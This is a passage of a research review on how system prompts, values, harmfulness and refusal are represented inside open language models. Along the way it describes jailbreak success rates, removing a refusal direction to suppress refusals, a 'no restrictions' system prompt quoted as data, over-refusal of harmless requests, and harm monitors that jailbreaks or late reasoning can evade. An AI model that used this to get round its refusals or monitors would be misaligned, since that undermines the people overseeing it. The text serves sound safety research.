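
The unprompted leftovers raise some tokens that look like topics, such as "tourist", "famous" and "picturesque" for tradition, and "business", "industry" and "portfolio" for power. Han and colleagues take these words as signs that the model connects a learned value with the situations where it tends to come up. But these words could equally come from sorting travel questions into one set and everything else into the other.

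Han and colleagues replaced the names of values in their prompts with descriptions of behaviour, such as a tendency to "seek out difficult tasks" for achievement. With the original prompts, the length-corrected score for variety in two-word sequences was 0.322, against 0.422 for unprompted vectors. The behavioural descriptions raised it to 0.400, closing more than three quarters of the gap. Han and colleagues call the recovery slight, and the new vectors still concentrated on a much narrower vocabulary than the unprompted ones. Even so, much of the loss in variety seems to come from naming the value. A hospital that wants a cautious assistant might get more natural answers if its system prompt describes cautious behaviour without using the word "security".

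### What the shared part contains

The two vectors for a value span a plane. Han and colleagues use singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions, to find the axis in this plane that captures most of both vectors. They call it the shared axis. The perpendicular axis captures the contrast between the vectors, with the unprompted side at one end and the prompted side at the other.

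In Schwartz's circle of values, benevolence is next to universalism and across from achievement. A two-dimensional projection of the ten shared axes retained 72.5% of their variance and grouped the values in much the same way. The match with the theoretical circle had an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 would be a perfect fit) for Schwartz's four broader groups of values, and was better than chance for the ten separate values. The contrast axes did not form a circle.

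This is the best evidence that the overlap concerns values, because compliance alone would not explain why benevolence sits beside universalism. But the circle could also arise because a single answer about helping strangers can count as expressing both values, and vectors built from many of the same answers will be similar. Even if the model represents how people's values relate, it may have learned this from text about people, and its own choices need not follow the same pattern. Models' answers in the questionnaire studies mentioned earlier did not follow it.

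### From vectors to neurons

Han and colleagues also traced their vectors to particular neurons. A neuron here is one intermediate unit of an MLP. It computes a single number from its input $x$, and the MLP adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number:

$$\Delta x = \sum_{i} \sigma\big(\langle x, w_{\text{in},i}\rangle\big)\,w_{\text{out},i}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the MLP's addition to the residual stream, $w_{\text{in},i}$ and $w_{\text{out},i}$ are the input and output weights of neuron $i$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The researchers kept the 15% of neurons whose output vectors had the largest component in a value's plane. They called a neuron shared if that component lay within 30 degrees of the shared axis, and assigned it to the prompted or unprompted side if the component lay within 30 degrees of the corresponding end of the contrast axis.

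Shared neurons outnumbered those in either of the other categories at every threshold tested, with totals between 5,663 and 36,929. Each category covers an equal range of angles, so random output directions would not produce this result. Amplifying the shared neurons often raised value scores more than amplifying the others. But an automated method that describes what activates a neuron found an identifiable value in only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons, so most "value neurons" probably have many other functions.

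Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, select neurons by their activations rather than by the direction of their output. They use 640 second-person descriptions of values and 15,000 questions about everyday scenarios to find neurons that activate differently for opposing aspects of a value. Manipulating these neurons changed the values the models expressed.

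Han and colleagues count Su and colleagues' study as research on prompted values, but its comparison has an advantage over theirs. If the model follows a description on both sides, neurons that merely track compliance should be active on both and largely cancel out. However, the comparison cannot show whether the same neurons matter when nobody requests a value. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate fluency, coherence or factual accuracy, so a manipulation that damaged the text in other ways could still count as a success. They use Schwartz's four broader dimensions, which overlap. For example, enjoying life belongs to both self-enhancement and openness to change.

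*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) uses a third selection rule. It records how often each neuron is active on text about each of twelve values, turns the frequencies into shares $\hat{p}_k$ that add up to one, and computes their entropy:

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{12}\hat{p}_k\log\hat{p}_k$$

A neuron that is active for only one value has an entropy of zero, and one equally active for all twelve has the maximum, about 2.48 with natural logarithms. The method keeps neurons with low entropy, so it would tend to discard a general compliance neuron. It would also tend to discard a neuron that responds to both benevolence and universalism, which is the kind that would produce Schwartz's circle. Two teams using different selection rules could easily find different "security neurons" in the same model.

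### Whether the model normally uses these directions

Steering and neuron amplification show what is sufficient to change an answer, but a system prompt that requests security may work differently. A more direct test would run the model with that prompt, remove the activations' component along the shared axis at every token, and check whether the answers stop favouring security. Repeating the test without a system prompt would show whether the learned value depends on the same axis.

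Showing that a value comes from training requires a separate test. Han and colleagues change the system prompt but not the training, so they call a value intrinsic when it was not requested in the system prompt. The value could instead be a response to the user's message, as when a question about salaries leads the model to talk about achievement. Running the same messages through the model as it was before conversational training would show how much that training contributed.

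In a summary for general readers, Han and colleagues conclude that training and prompting are "not simple substitutes". This is a reasonable working assumption for the models they studied most closely, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They also ran some of the tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, which are still small by the standards of commercial chatbots.

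## How deeply different system prompts change a model's activations

Han and colleagues found that prompts for ten different values changed Qwen's activations in partly the same way, but they did not compare value prompts with other kinds of system prompt. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, compared different kinds of system prompt in 17 openly released models. Prompts that set a persona or an output format changed activations in many layers, while safety rules changed them in only a few. Usama and Chang conclude that models detect safety prompts but do not deeply act on them.

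The gap between personas and safety rules is large and appears in both small and large models. The conclusion about safety is much weaker, because the experiment's questions rarely called for a safety rule.

### Comparing two runs of the same question

The models have between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each processed 100 general questions once without a system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts. The questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following.

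Usama and Chang compared the runs with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two sets of activations are. Take one question and one layer. Let $X$ be a matrix of the activations without a system prompt, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, and let $Y$ be the matrix with a system prompt. The two need the same number of rows, so the comparison presumably covers only the tokens of the question. Subtracting each column's average over the tokens gives $\bar{X}$ and $\bar{Y}$, and then

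$$\mathrm{CKA}(\bar{X}, \bar{Y}) = \frac{\|\bar{Y}^\top \bar{X}\|_F^2}{\|\bar{X}^\top \bar{X}\|_F \,\|\bar{Y}^\top \bar{Y}\|_F}$$

The symbol $\top$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the tokens are arranged the same way relative to one another in both runs, and a CKA of 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated.

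Suppose a question has three tokens with the activations (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 0). If a system prompt moves the middle one to (2, 0), CKA drops to 0.32. If the prompt instead adds (0, 5) to all three, CKA stays at 1, because subtracting the averages removes the change. Han and colleagues' steering also added the same vector to every token, so CKA at the layer where they added it would have stayed at 1, even though the model's answers changed.

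Rotating all the activations together, or rescaling them uniformly, also leaves CKA unchanged. The rotation can still change the model's output, because a token's logit depends on the direction of the final vector.

Small changes barely register either. Usama and Chang derive a bound for a prompt that changes $\bar{X}$ by $E$:

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA} \;\le\; \frac{2\|E\|_F^2}{\|\bar{X}^\top \bar{X}\|_F} + \text{smaller terms}$$

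Because the size of $E$ is squared, a change half as large can lower CKA by only about a quarter as much. Usama and Chang count this as an advantage because it makes the measure robust to small disturbances. But a small change in the right direction can turn an answer into a refusal.

They then define a prompt's penetration as the share of layers where CKA, averaged over the 100 questions, is below 0.95:

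$$\mathrm{Pen}(s) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\overline{\mathrm{CKA}}^{(\ell)}(s, s_0) < 0.95\right]$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $s_0$ is the run without one, and $L$ is the number of layers. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a layer that meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

To justify the threshold, they compared halves of the data under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They place the threshold about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16, since (0.997 − 0.95) / 0.003 ≈ 15.7. That is still far outside the noise, so a layer that counts as changed almost certainly did change. The threshold may also miss real changes, since a layer with an average CKA of 0.96 doesn't count towards penetration even though it is about 12 standard deviations below the average for identical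 prompts.

### Which prompts change the most layers

The table gives average penetration in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | One of its four prompts | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
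| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The order seems to depend on how far the requested style departs from the model's usual one. Among the personas, the prompt for a Shakespearean actor who must answer in iambic pentameter changed 61.2% of layers, and the one for a kindergarten teacher changed 36.2%. The domain prompts also assign a role but don't ask for a particular style, and they changed about half as many layers as the personas. Prompt length does not explain the order, since the safety prompts average 15.0 tokens and the personas 13.8.

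The safety average includes one prompt that lifts restrictions ("You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely."), but all four prompts in the category scored low. A statistical test found no difference between the safety and minimal categories, but with only 14 models, this is weak evidence that they are equal.

Overall penetration ranged from 3.6% (1 of 28 layers) in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8% (22 of 32 layers) in OLMo-2-7B. The overall figures for all 14 smaller models correspond to whole numbers of layers, which suggests that Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the prompts before applying the threshold. Their text instead describes averaging the 20 prompts' separate percentages. The two methods give different results, with the 14 overall figures averaging 33.3% and the five category figures averaging 26.6%. A model's overall figure is therefore not directly comparable with the percentages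 in the table.

Model size has a less consistent effect than the type of prompt. Penetration in the Qwen2.5 family rises to 18.8% at 14 billion parameters and then nearly levels off, reaching 20.1% at 72 billion. In Llama models and a close relative, it rises from 35.7% at 3 billion to 64.2% at 70 billion. Safety prompts rank near the lowest even in the largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, their penetration is 9.1%, compared with 81.5% for persona prompts.

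### What a linear probe adds

Safety prompts score low, but they still seem to reach the question's activations. Usama and Chang subtracted the activation without a system prompt from the activation with one, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the prompt's category from the difference $x$. The probe learns a vector $w_k$ and a number $b_k$ for each category $k$, and predicts the category with the highest value of $w_k \cdot x + b_k$. Mean accuracy was 97.8%, and no layer of the 14 models fell below 85%; always guessing one of the larger categories would give 21%. The prompt evidently leaves a trace in every layer, including those where CKA stays close to 1.

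A system prompt can leave a detectable trace in a model's activations without affecting its answer. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, later layers use only the first, and a safety prompt raises the second from 0 to 1. A probe on that layer could detect the prompt every time, but the model's answer would be the same as without it.

The high accuracy may not even show that the model represents "safety" as a category. The probe's data came from 19 prompts with 100 questions each, and Usama and Chang do not say whether they kept all the samples from one prompt together when they split the data for training and testing. If they didn't, the probe could learn the 19 wordings and which category each belongs to. A linear classifier can sort 19 distinct points into any five groups in a space with thousands of dimensions.

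A control task guards against this mistake. The researcher randomly assigns the 19 prompts to five groups, perhaps putting the Shakespearean actor prompt with the bullet-point and cardiologist prompts, and trains the same kind of probe on these groups. If the new probe also reaches 98%, the original result shows only that different prompts produce distinguishable activations. If it does much worse, the activations probably reflect the real categories. Researchers call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. A stricter check would train the probe on three prompts from each category and test it on the fourth.

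### Safety prompts need something unsafe to act on

One of the safety prompts tells the model to refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities. This rule doesn't apply to a request to explain photosynthesis, so we would expect low penetration there whether the model follows the rule perfectly or ignores it. The Grok case was similar, because the tone instruction would have looked harmless in a thread about tomatoes.

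Safety prompts often have a large effect when requests are harmful. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave eight small chat models 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones built around the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recyclable materials. Adding Llama 2's standard safety prompt cut compliance with the harmful questions from 54% to 2% in Orca 2 and from 27% to zero in a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. Different safety prompts moved the activation at the last token in similar directions, towards more refusal, for both harmful and harmless questions. Llama 2's refusal rate on the harmless questions rose from 4% to 21%.

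More recent models show the same pattern. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to trick models into harmful answers. A safety system prompt reduced the share of successful attacks from 48.5% to 30.6% and raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 7.6%. The prompt clearly affected the model's behavior, but it gave only partial protection.

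What the prompts seem to change is mainly the general willingness to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate this from the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, using two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

$H$ is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, and $FA$ is the share of safe requests it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A higher $d'$ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more of both.

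Prompts that stressed refusing gave a lower $c$ than prompts that stressed answering in all 13 models, with averages of 0.302 and 0.553. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the reported averages, this shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions lowered $c$ further but had no reliable effect on $d'$. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so this evidence comes mostly from open models.

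This gives some support to Usama and Chang's view. A general lean towards refusal could well be a simpler change than adopting the voice of a Shakespearean actor, and it might take fewer layers. But it still changes what the model does, and CKA does not detect a shift common to all tokens.

### Opposite instructions with matching profiles

Usama and Chang also compared the restrictive safety prompts with the permissive one. They plotted CKA layer by layer for each, and the two profiles had an average correlation of 0.997 across the 14 smaller models. They conclude that both kinds of instruction "engage near-identical computational pathways".

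The profiles show how much each layer changed, but not how. If one prompt changes the activations by $E$ and another by $-E$, the largest term in the drop in CKA is the same for both, because it depends on the square of the change. Two prompts that pushed the model in opposite directions could therefore produce almost identical profiles. It would be more informative to compare the restrictive and permissive runs directly, or to measure the cosine between the two changes. It would also help to know how well the safety profile correlates with the persona profile, since some layers may be easier to disturb whatever the prompt.

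The causal evidence concerns a different behaviour. The experiment used activation patching to replace activations from a run with a system prompt with those from a run without one, at either the five layers with the lowest CKA or the five with the highest. It measured the share of output lines that looked like code across ten requests, such as writing a Python function that reverses a string. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the low-CKA layers changed the output more than replacing the high-CKA layers did.

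This is decent evidence that those layers matter for format, but the test didn't involve refusal. The comparison is also somewhat lopsided, because where CKA is close to 1, the two runs' activations are probably similar, so swapping them would have little effect even if the layer is important. A fairer control would make changes of equal size at both sets of layers.

Models with higher penetration gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761, but this doesn't settle the question about safety either. Usama and Chang measured variety by how little the wording overlapped, and a persona changes the wording of nearly every answer, while a safety rule should leave most answers unchanged. The correlation also compares whole models, so it doesn't show that a prompt with low penetration has little effect within a model.

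### How a model stores an instruction

A model may store an instruction in one place and use it only later. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They gave a model the same word with different instructions, such as to give an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. Then they replaced the instruction with a filler token and copied in the activation that the original instruction produced at its last token. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so that activation, which they call an instruction vector, carried usable information about the task.

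The instruction came before the word, so the model built this vector without information about what it would be applied to. If safety rules work the same way, the rule would sit in the activations of the system prompt's own tokens, and later tokens could retrieve it through attention when a question made it relevant. The system prompt might then hardly change the activations of a harmless question. This is an extrapolation, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues used short tasks with one clear answer and no safety rules.

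Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probes are more convincing than the one for prompt categories. For the paired tasks, they wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction so that a probe could not succeed by memorising a few wordings. The probe still identified the task more than 98% of the time, both in base models and in models further trained to follow instructions. They also traced the paths from instruction to answer and found that different tasks use similar attention heads in the early layers but different heads in later ones. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each gather information from other tokens.) They argue that base models already encode the instruction, but that only further training lets the instruction determine which later heads are used for the task.

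If that is right, it is an example of a model holding information without fully using it. The division is probably not so sharp, because copying the vectors also helped the base models, and the path tracing covered only the 1-billion-parameter versions. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports similar evidence for Llama models, where the heads that matter most for following instructions attend much more to the instruction's tokens than the same heads do in the base model.

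Copying the vectors from two layers at once often helped more than the two separate effects added together:

$$f(\{i, j\}) > f(\{i\}) + f(\{j\})$$

where $f$ is the improvement from copying the listed layers. Testing one layer at a time could therefore miss most of the effect.

The number of layers involved may also be a poor measure of an instruction's strength. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) studies how models that take more than one type of input, such as text and images, handle instructions about which input to follow. It reports that the early attention layers pass information along without sorting it, and that a small number of heads in deep layers largely determine which input the model follows. A safety rule that worked through a few late heads could have very low penetration and still decide the answer.

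Attention to the system prompt is an equally unreliable guide to the prompt's influence. Chen and colleagues' training method, HIPO, rewards a model for being useful to the user as long as it follows the system prompt well enough. In tests where the two conflicted, HIPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's compliance score from 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among attention heads chosen because they look far back, the share of attention on the system prompt just before the reply was already 82.2% before training and rose only to 82.7%. Chen and colleagues caution that attention weights do not prove causation.

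### An experiment that would settle it

A better test of Usama and Chang's claim would use pairs of harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, like those of Zheng and colleagues. The model would answer each question under a safety rule, a permissive instruction and a neutral prompt, all of equal length, with many sampled replies per condition. The researcher would count refusals and measure activations at the question's tokens and at the last token before the reply. Besides CKA, the test would need a measure that keeps the average shift, such as the distance between two runs' activations.

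The results could come out in several ways:

- The safety rule doesn't change refusals of harmful questions, although a probe that passes a control task can detect it. The model then encodes the rule without acting on it, as Usama and Chang claim.
- Refusals go up and CKA falls sharply, but only for harmful questions. In that case the original 7.3% came from the choice of questions.
- Refusals go up while CKA stays near 1. The model acts on the rule through a change that CKA misses, or through very few layers.

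To tell the last two possibilities apart, the researcher would replace activations in the safety run with those from the neutral run, individually and in combination, and check which replacements remove the extra refusals. If replacing the activations of one or two late layers is enough, the rule is shallow in Usama and Chang's sense but still works. Testing jailbreaks against rules of different depths would then show whether shallow rules are easier to break. Usama and Chang suggest shallowness as an explanation for successful jailbreaks, but they did not test any jailbreaks.

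## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse at different token positions

A safety rule could take effect after the question ends. Usama and Chang's comparison presumably covered only the question's tokens, but the model also processes the chat template's closing tokens before it replies. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the template. It concludes that the end of the request mainly encodes whether the request is harmful, while the end of the template mainly encodes whether the model will refuse.

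Later studies support a distinction between recognising harm and deciding to refuse, but it holds better on average than for single requests. One of the main causal tests also failed when another researcher repeated it on a Llama model.

### Why two tokens can hold different information

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill the lights in my room?" The question mark and the last template token can both attend to the whole question, and the template's text is the same for every request.

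The two positions can still encode different things, because attention at each position depends on the activation there. A question mark and a template marker start from different vectors, so attention from each can weight "kill" and "lights" differently. The model also predicts a template marker after the question mark, whatever the user asked, but at the end of the template it predicts the first word of the reply, such as "Sorry" or "Sure". Training a model to refuse therefore probably shapes its activations at the end of the template most directly. Refusal depends partly on the template's closing tokens, which makes the chat template an entry stage for refusal.

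### Harmful requests that models answer, and harmless ones they refuse

Zhao and colleagues studied three open chat models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). Harmful requests that a model refuses differ from harmless ones that it answers in both harm and refusal, so comparing these groups can't separate harm from refusal. The useful cases are harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful ones that it answers. For instance, Llama 3 refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", presumably because of the word "sever".

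For each layer and position, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and those of accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mismatched request by its similarity to the two averages:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here $h$ is the request's activation and each $\mu$ is a group's average. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful group than to the other group. If the refused harmful group's average is (4, 3), the other group's is (0, 5) and the request's activation is (3, 4), the cosines are 0.96 and 0.80, and the score is 0.16.

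On average, the mismatched requests changed sides between the two positions in all three models:

| Request | At the end of the request | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Nearer refused harmful | Nearer accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Nearer accepted harmless | Nearer refused harmful |

The grouping by harm appeared in nearly every layer, while the grouping by refusal appeared early in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mismatch by harm in all three models.

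The choice of requests may exaggerate the contrast. Zhao and colleagues selected accepted harmful requests separately for the two positions. For the end of the template, they needed Sorry-Bench, a broader collection, because the models refused almost everything in the other two collections. If the Sorry-Bench requests were milder, that would also make them score closer to the harmless group. A plot of Llama 2's scores is less open to this problem because it shows both scores for each request. Many accepted harmful requests still scored as harmful at the end of the request, and refused harmless ones scored clearly as harmless.

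The labels are also rough, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a set phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". This would miss a refusal worded unusually and wrongly count a reply that apologises and then helps. A request that the model refuses in only some samples could end up in either group.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that, at layer 11 of the model it tested, the representations of harmless requests the model refused overlapped with those of requests it answered. This may conflict with the table, depending on the token position. Zhao and colleagues would predict the overlap if it was measured at the end of the request, but it would contradict them if it was measured at the end of the template.

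### Could killing the lights cause harm?

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means vector between the two groups at each position, as Han and colleagues did for values. This gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals of up to 94% of them and the refusal direction up to 100%. A refusal therefore doesn't reveal whether steering made the request look harmful to the model or simply made "Sorry" more likely. To separate these possibilities, the researchers designed a "reply inversion" test in which a judgement of harm calls for a yes:

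1. They write the request as something the user wants to do, such as killing the lights, and append a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without steering, the model answers "No".
3. They add the harmfulness direction to the tokens before the appended question. The model starts to answer "Certainly".
4. They remove that direction and add the refusal direction. The model generally still answers "No".

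Judging a request harmful and tending to say no have the same result in an ordinary reply, but opposite results here. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to the affirmative one that fits a harmful request. With harmful requests, reversing the harmfulness direction produced "No", while reversing the refusal direction did not.

Step 4 is weaker evidence than step 3 because the model was already answering "No", so a vector that made "No" more likely could not visibly change the answer. Reversing the refusal direction on harmless requests was more informative, as it tended to produce "Certainly". This makes sense if the direction mostly affects the choice between yes and no. It would be odd if a weaker inclination to refuse made turning off the lights seem dangerous.

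The comparison also changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to, so some of the difference in results could come from the choice of tokens. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question. They added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the template, because it had almost no effect when they added it only to the request's tokens.

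*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter version that used vectors of matched length and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped none of Llama's replies and even pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a separate judgement of harm is therefore decent for Qwen models but doubtful for Llama.

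### What became of the single refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream mediated refusal in many open models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions, not just one, could do the same.

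Researchers usually computed the 2024 direction at the end of the template by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Models mostly refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so the contrast could capture refusal just as well as harm. Zhao and colleagues accept that the direction controls refusal, but dispute the common assumption that it represents the model's assessment of harm.

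*Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, still uses the refusal direction to measure harmfulness. It scores extracts from the context by how far their activations point along that direction. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a harmful extract could score low when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal signal, which is when the defence is most needed. Scoring extracts rather than the whole prompt might reduce the problem.

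Zhao and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, and applied their method to Llama and Qwen models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The separation is therefore probably not limited to small, old models.

The separation between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer, however. In Llama-3.1-8B they are most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers. Zhao and colleagues' steering for refusal worked best at about layers 9 to 13, though in slightly older models. Harm and refusal may therefore be less separate in the middle layers, where steering has the strongest effect.

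Chua and colleagues also measured activations during the reply. Some jailbreaks kept the harm signal low at the end of the request, but it returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, so it is worth measuring during the reply too.

They then trained models to activate the two directions together on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43% to 9%. Ordinary training on the same data reduced it to 16%. The model trained that way also refused 24% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 3.5% under the new method. This suggests the gap between the directions matters in practice, although the new method also had other components.

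Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, found a similar order of events with a different method. They used a second model to translate the activations of Gemma-3-27B into plain language. When a clinical request was unsafe, the translations described it as harmful before Gemma had written any of its answer. This supports the earlier finding without relying on a harmfulness direction, but some of the content of the translations could come from the translating model rather than from Gemma's activations.

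### Where training comes in

Recognising harm and deciding to refuse seem to come from different stages of training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that a linear probe can distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models, before any training to follow instructions. In the instruction-tuned versions, the MLP layers contribute more strongly and more specifically to refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model, so most of it arose after the base model was trained.

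Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment fits this account. They trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the end of the request hardly changed. A developer who sees such a model comply could wrongly conclude that it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Using the harm score as a monitor

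Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score over all layers at the end of the request and flags the request if the average is positive. It doesn't need a second model, but it does need 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the group averages. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. Each cell below gives Latent Guard's accuracy first and Llama Guard 3's second, in per cent.

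| Test requests | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with a set template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless but refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

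Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one, which is impressive for such a simple method. Its results on harmless requests show that it doesn't succeed by flagging everything.

The last row gives weaker support to the underlying theory. If the end of the request reliably encoded harm, Latent Guard should catch nearly all harmful requests that the models accepted. It caught 94% with Llama 2, but only 59% with Llama 3 and 55% with Qwen2. The average can fall on the harmful side even when a large minority of requests fall on the other side.

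The detector also depends heavily on its examples. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the version for Qwen2 initially caught 21.5% of the sexual content, compared with 92.4% for Llama Guard 3. Adding about 50 examples from the same category raised the Qwen2 version's rate to 94.1%. On the ToxicChat test set, the versions for Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught about a third of the unsafe messages, and Llama Guard 3 caught 47%. The Llama 2 version caught 73% but flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages.

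One reason may be that the model encodes different kinds of harm differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the average for refusal directions was 0.89. In the inversion test, reversing the category's own harmfulness direction changed the answer to every request, but reversing the direction for political campaigning changed only 32% of the answers.

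Zhao and colleagues see the similar refusal directions as a sign that the end of the template encodes surface-level refusal. The similarity may also arise partly because activations there vary along few dimensions, which can make directions look alike whatever they represent. In four models, Reblitz-Richardson measured only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions at the end of the template, many fewer than at the request's own tokens.

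### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model generates a passage of reasoning between the end of the template and the answer. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that such models favour an affirmative first token, such as "Okay", whether or not they go on to refuse. A readout based on that token would therefore count many eventual refusals as compliance.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the activation at the first reasoning token in four open models to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on refusals and on compliant answers) was 76% to 88%. A probe given only the text of that token performed near chance. Ri and colleagues labelled refusals by a vote of four classifiers, so set phrases can't explain the result.

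They also looked for the signal in the prompt, excluding the template's fixed text. It was weak through most of the user's message but rose sharply near the end. This is slightly at odds with Zhao and colleagues' account, because it suggests that information about refusal is already available before the closing tokens. However, the probe might have detected how harmful the request was, since a model is more likely to refuse more harmful requests. Comparing equally harmful requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

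Reblitz-Richardson found this split between recognising harm and deciding to refuse in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the later refusal direction. In small tests, with 7 and 10 requests, changing the reasoning text could still turn compliance into refusal or the reverse, so the decision was not final at the end of the request.

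Ri and colleagues tested the same model and three others, and found that 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority result whether reasoning was on or off. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's finding, because the reasoning supplied there may be unlike anything the model would normally write, and so could change refusals that the model's own reasoning rarely changes.

The signal can also change late. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of several models. In poorly aligned models, the score stayed high for most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the end. In better-aligned ones, it fell little or rose. A monitor that checked only the end of the template would miss the drop.

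## Preference training traced to layers by exchanging activations

Most of OLMo-3's refusal direction arose after its base training, so later training seems to install much of a model's default behaviour. Part of that later training is preference training, which uses pairs of replies to teach a model to favour the better one. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) tried to find the layers through which this training takes effect by exchanging activations between a small Llama model and its preference-tuned version. Chaudhury concludes that the preference works through a narrow band of middle layers, above all layer 8 of 16 (numbered from 0).

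The experiment makes it plausible that middle-layer activations can transfer a preference from one model to another. It does not show that layer 8 stores the preference, and some of its results are hard to reconcile with that idea.

### Copying one layer into another model

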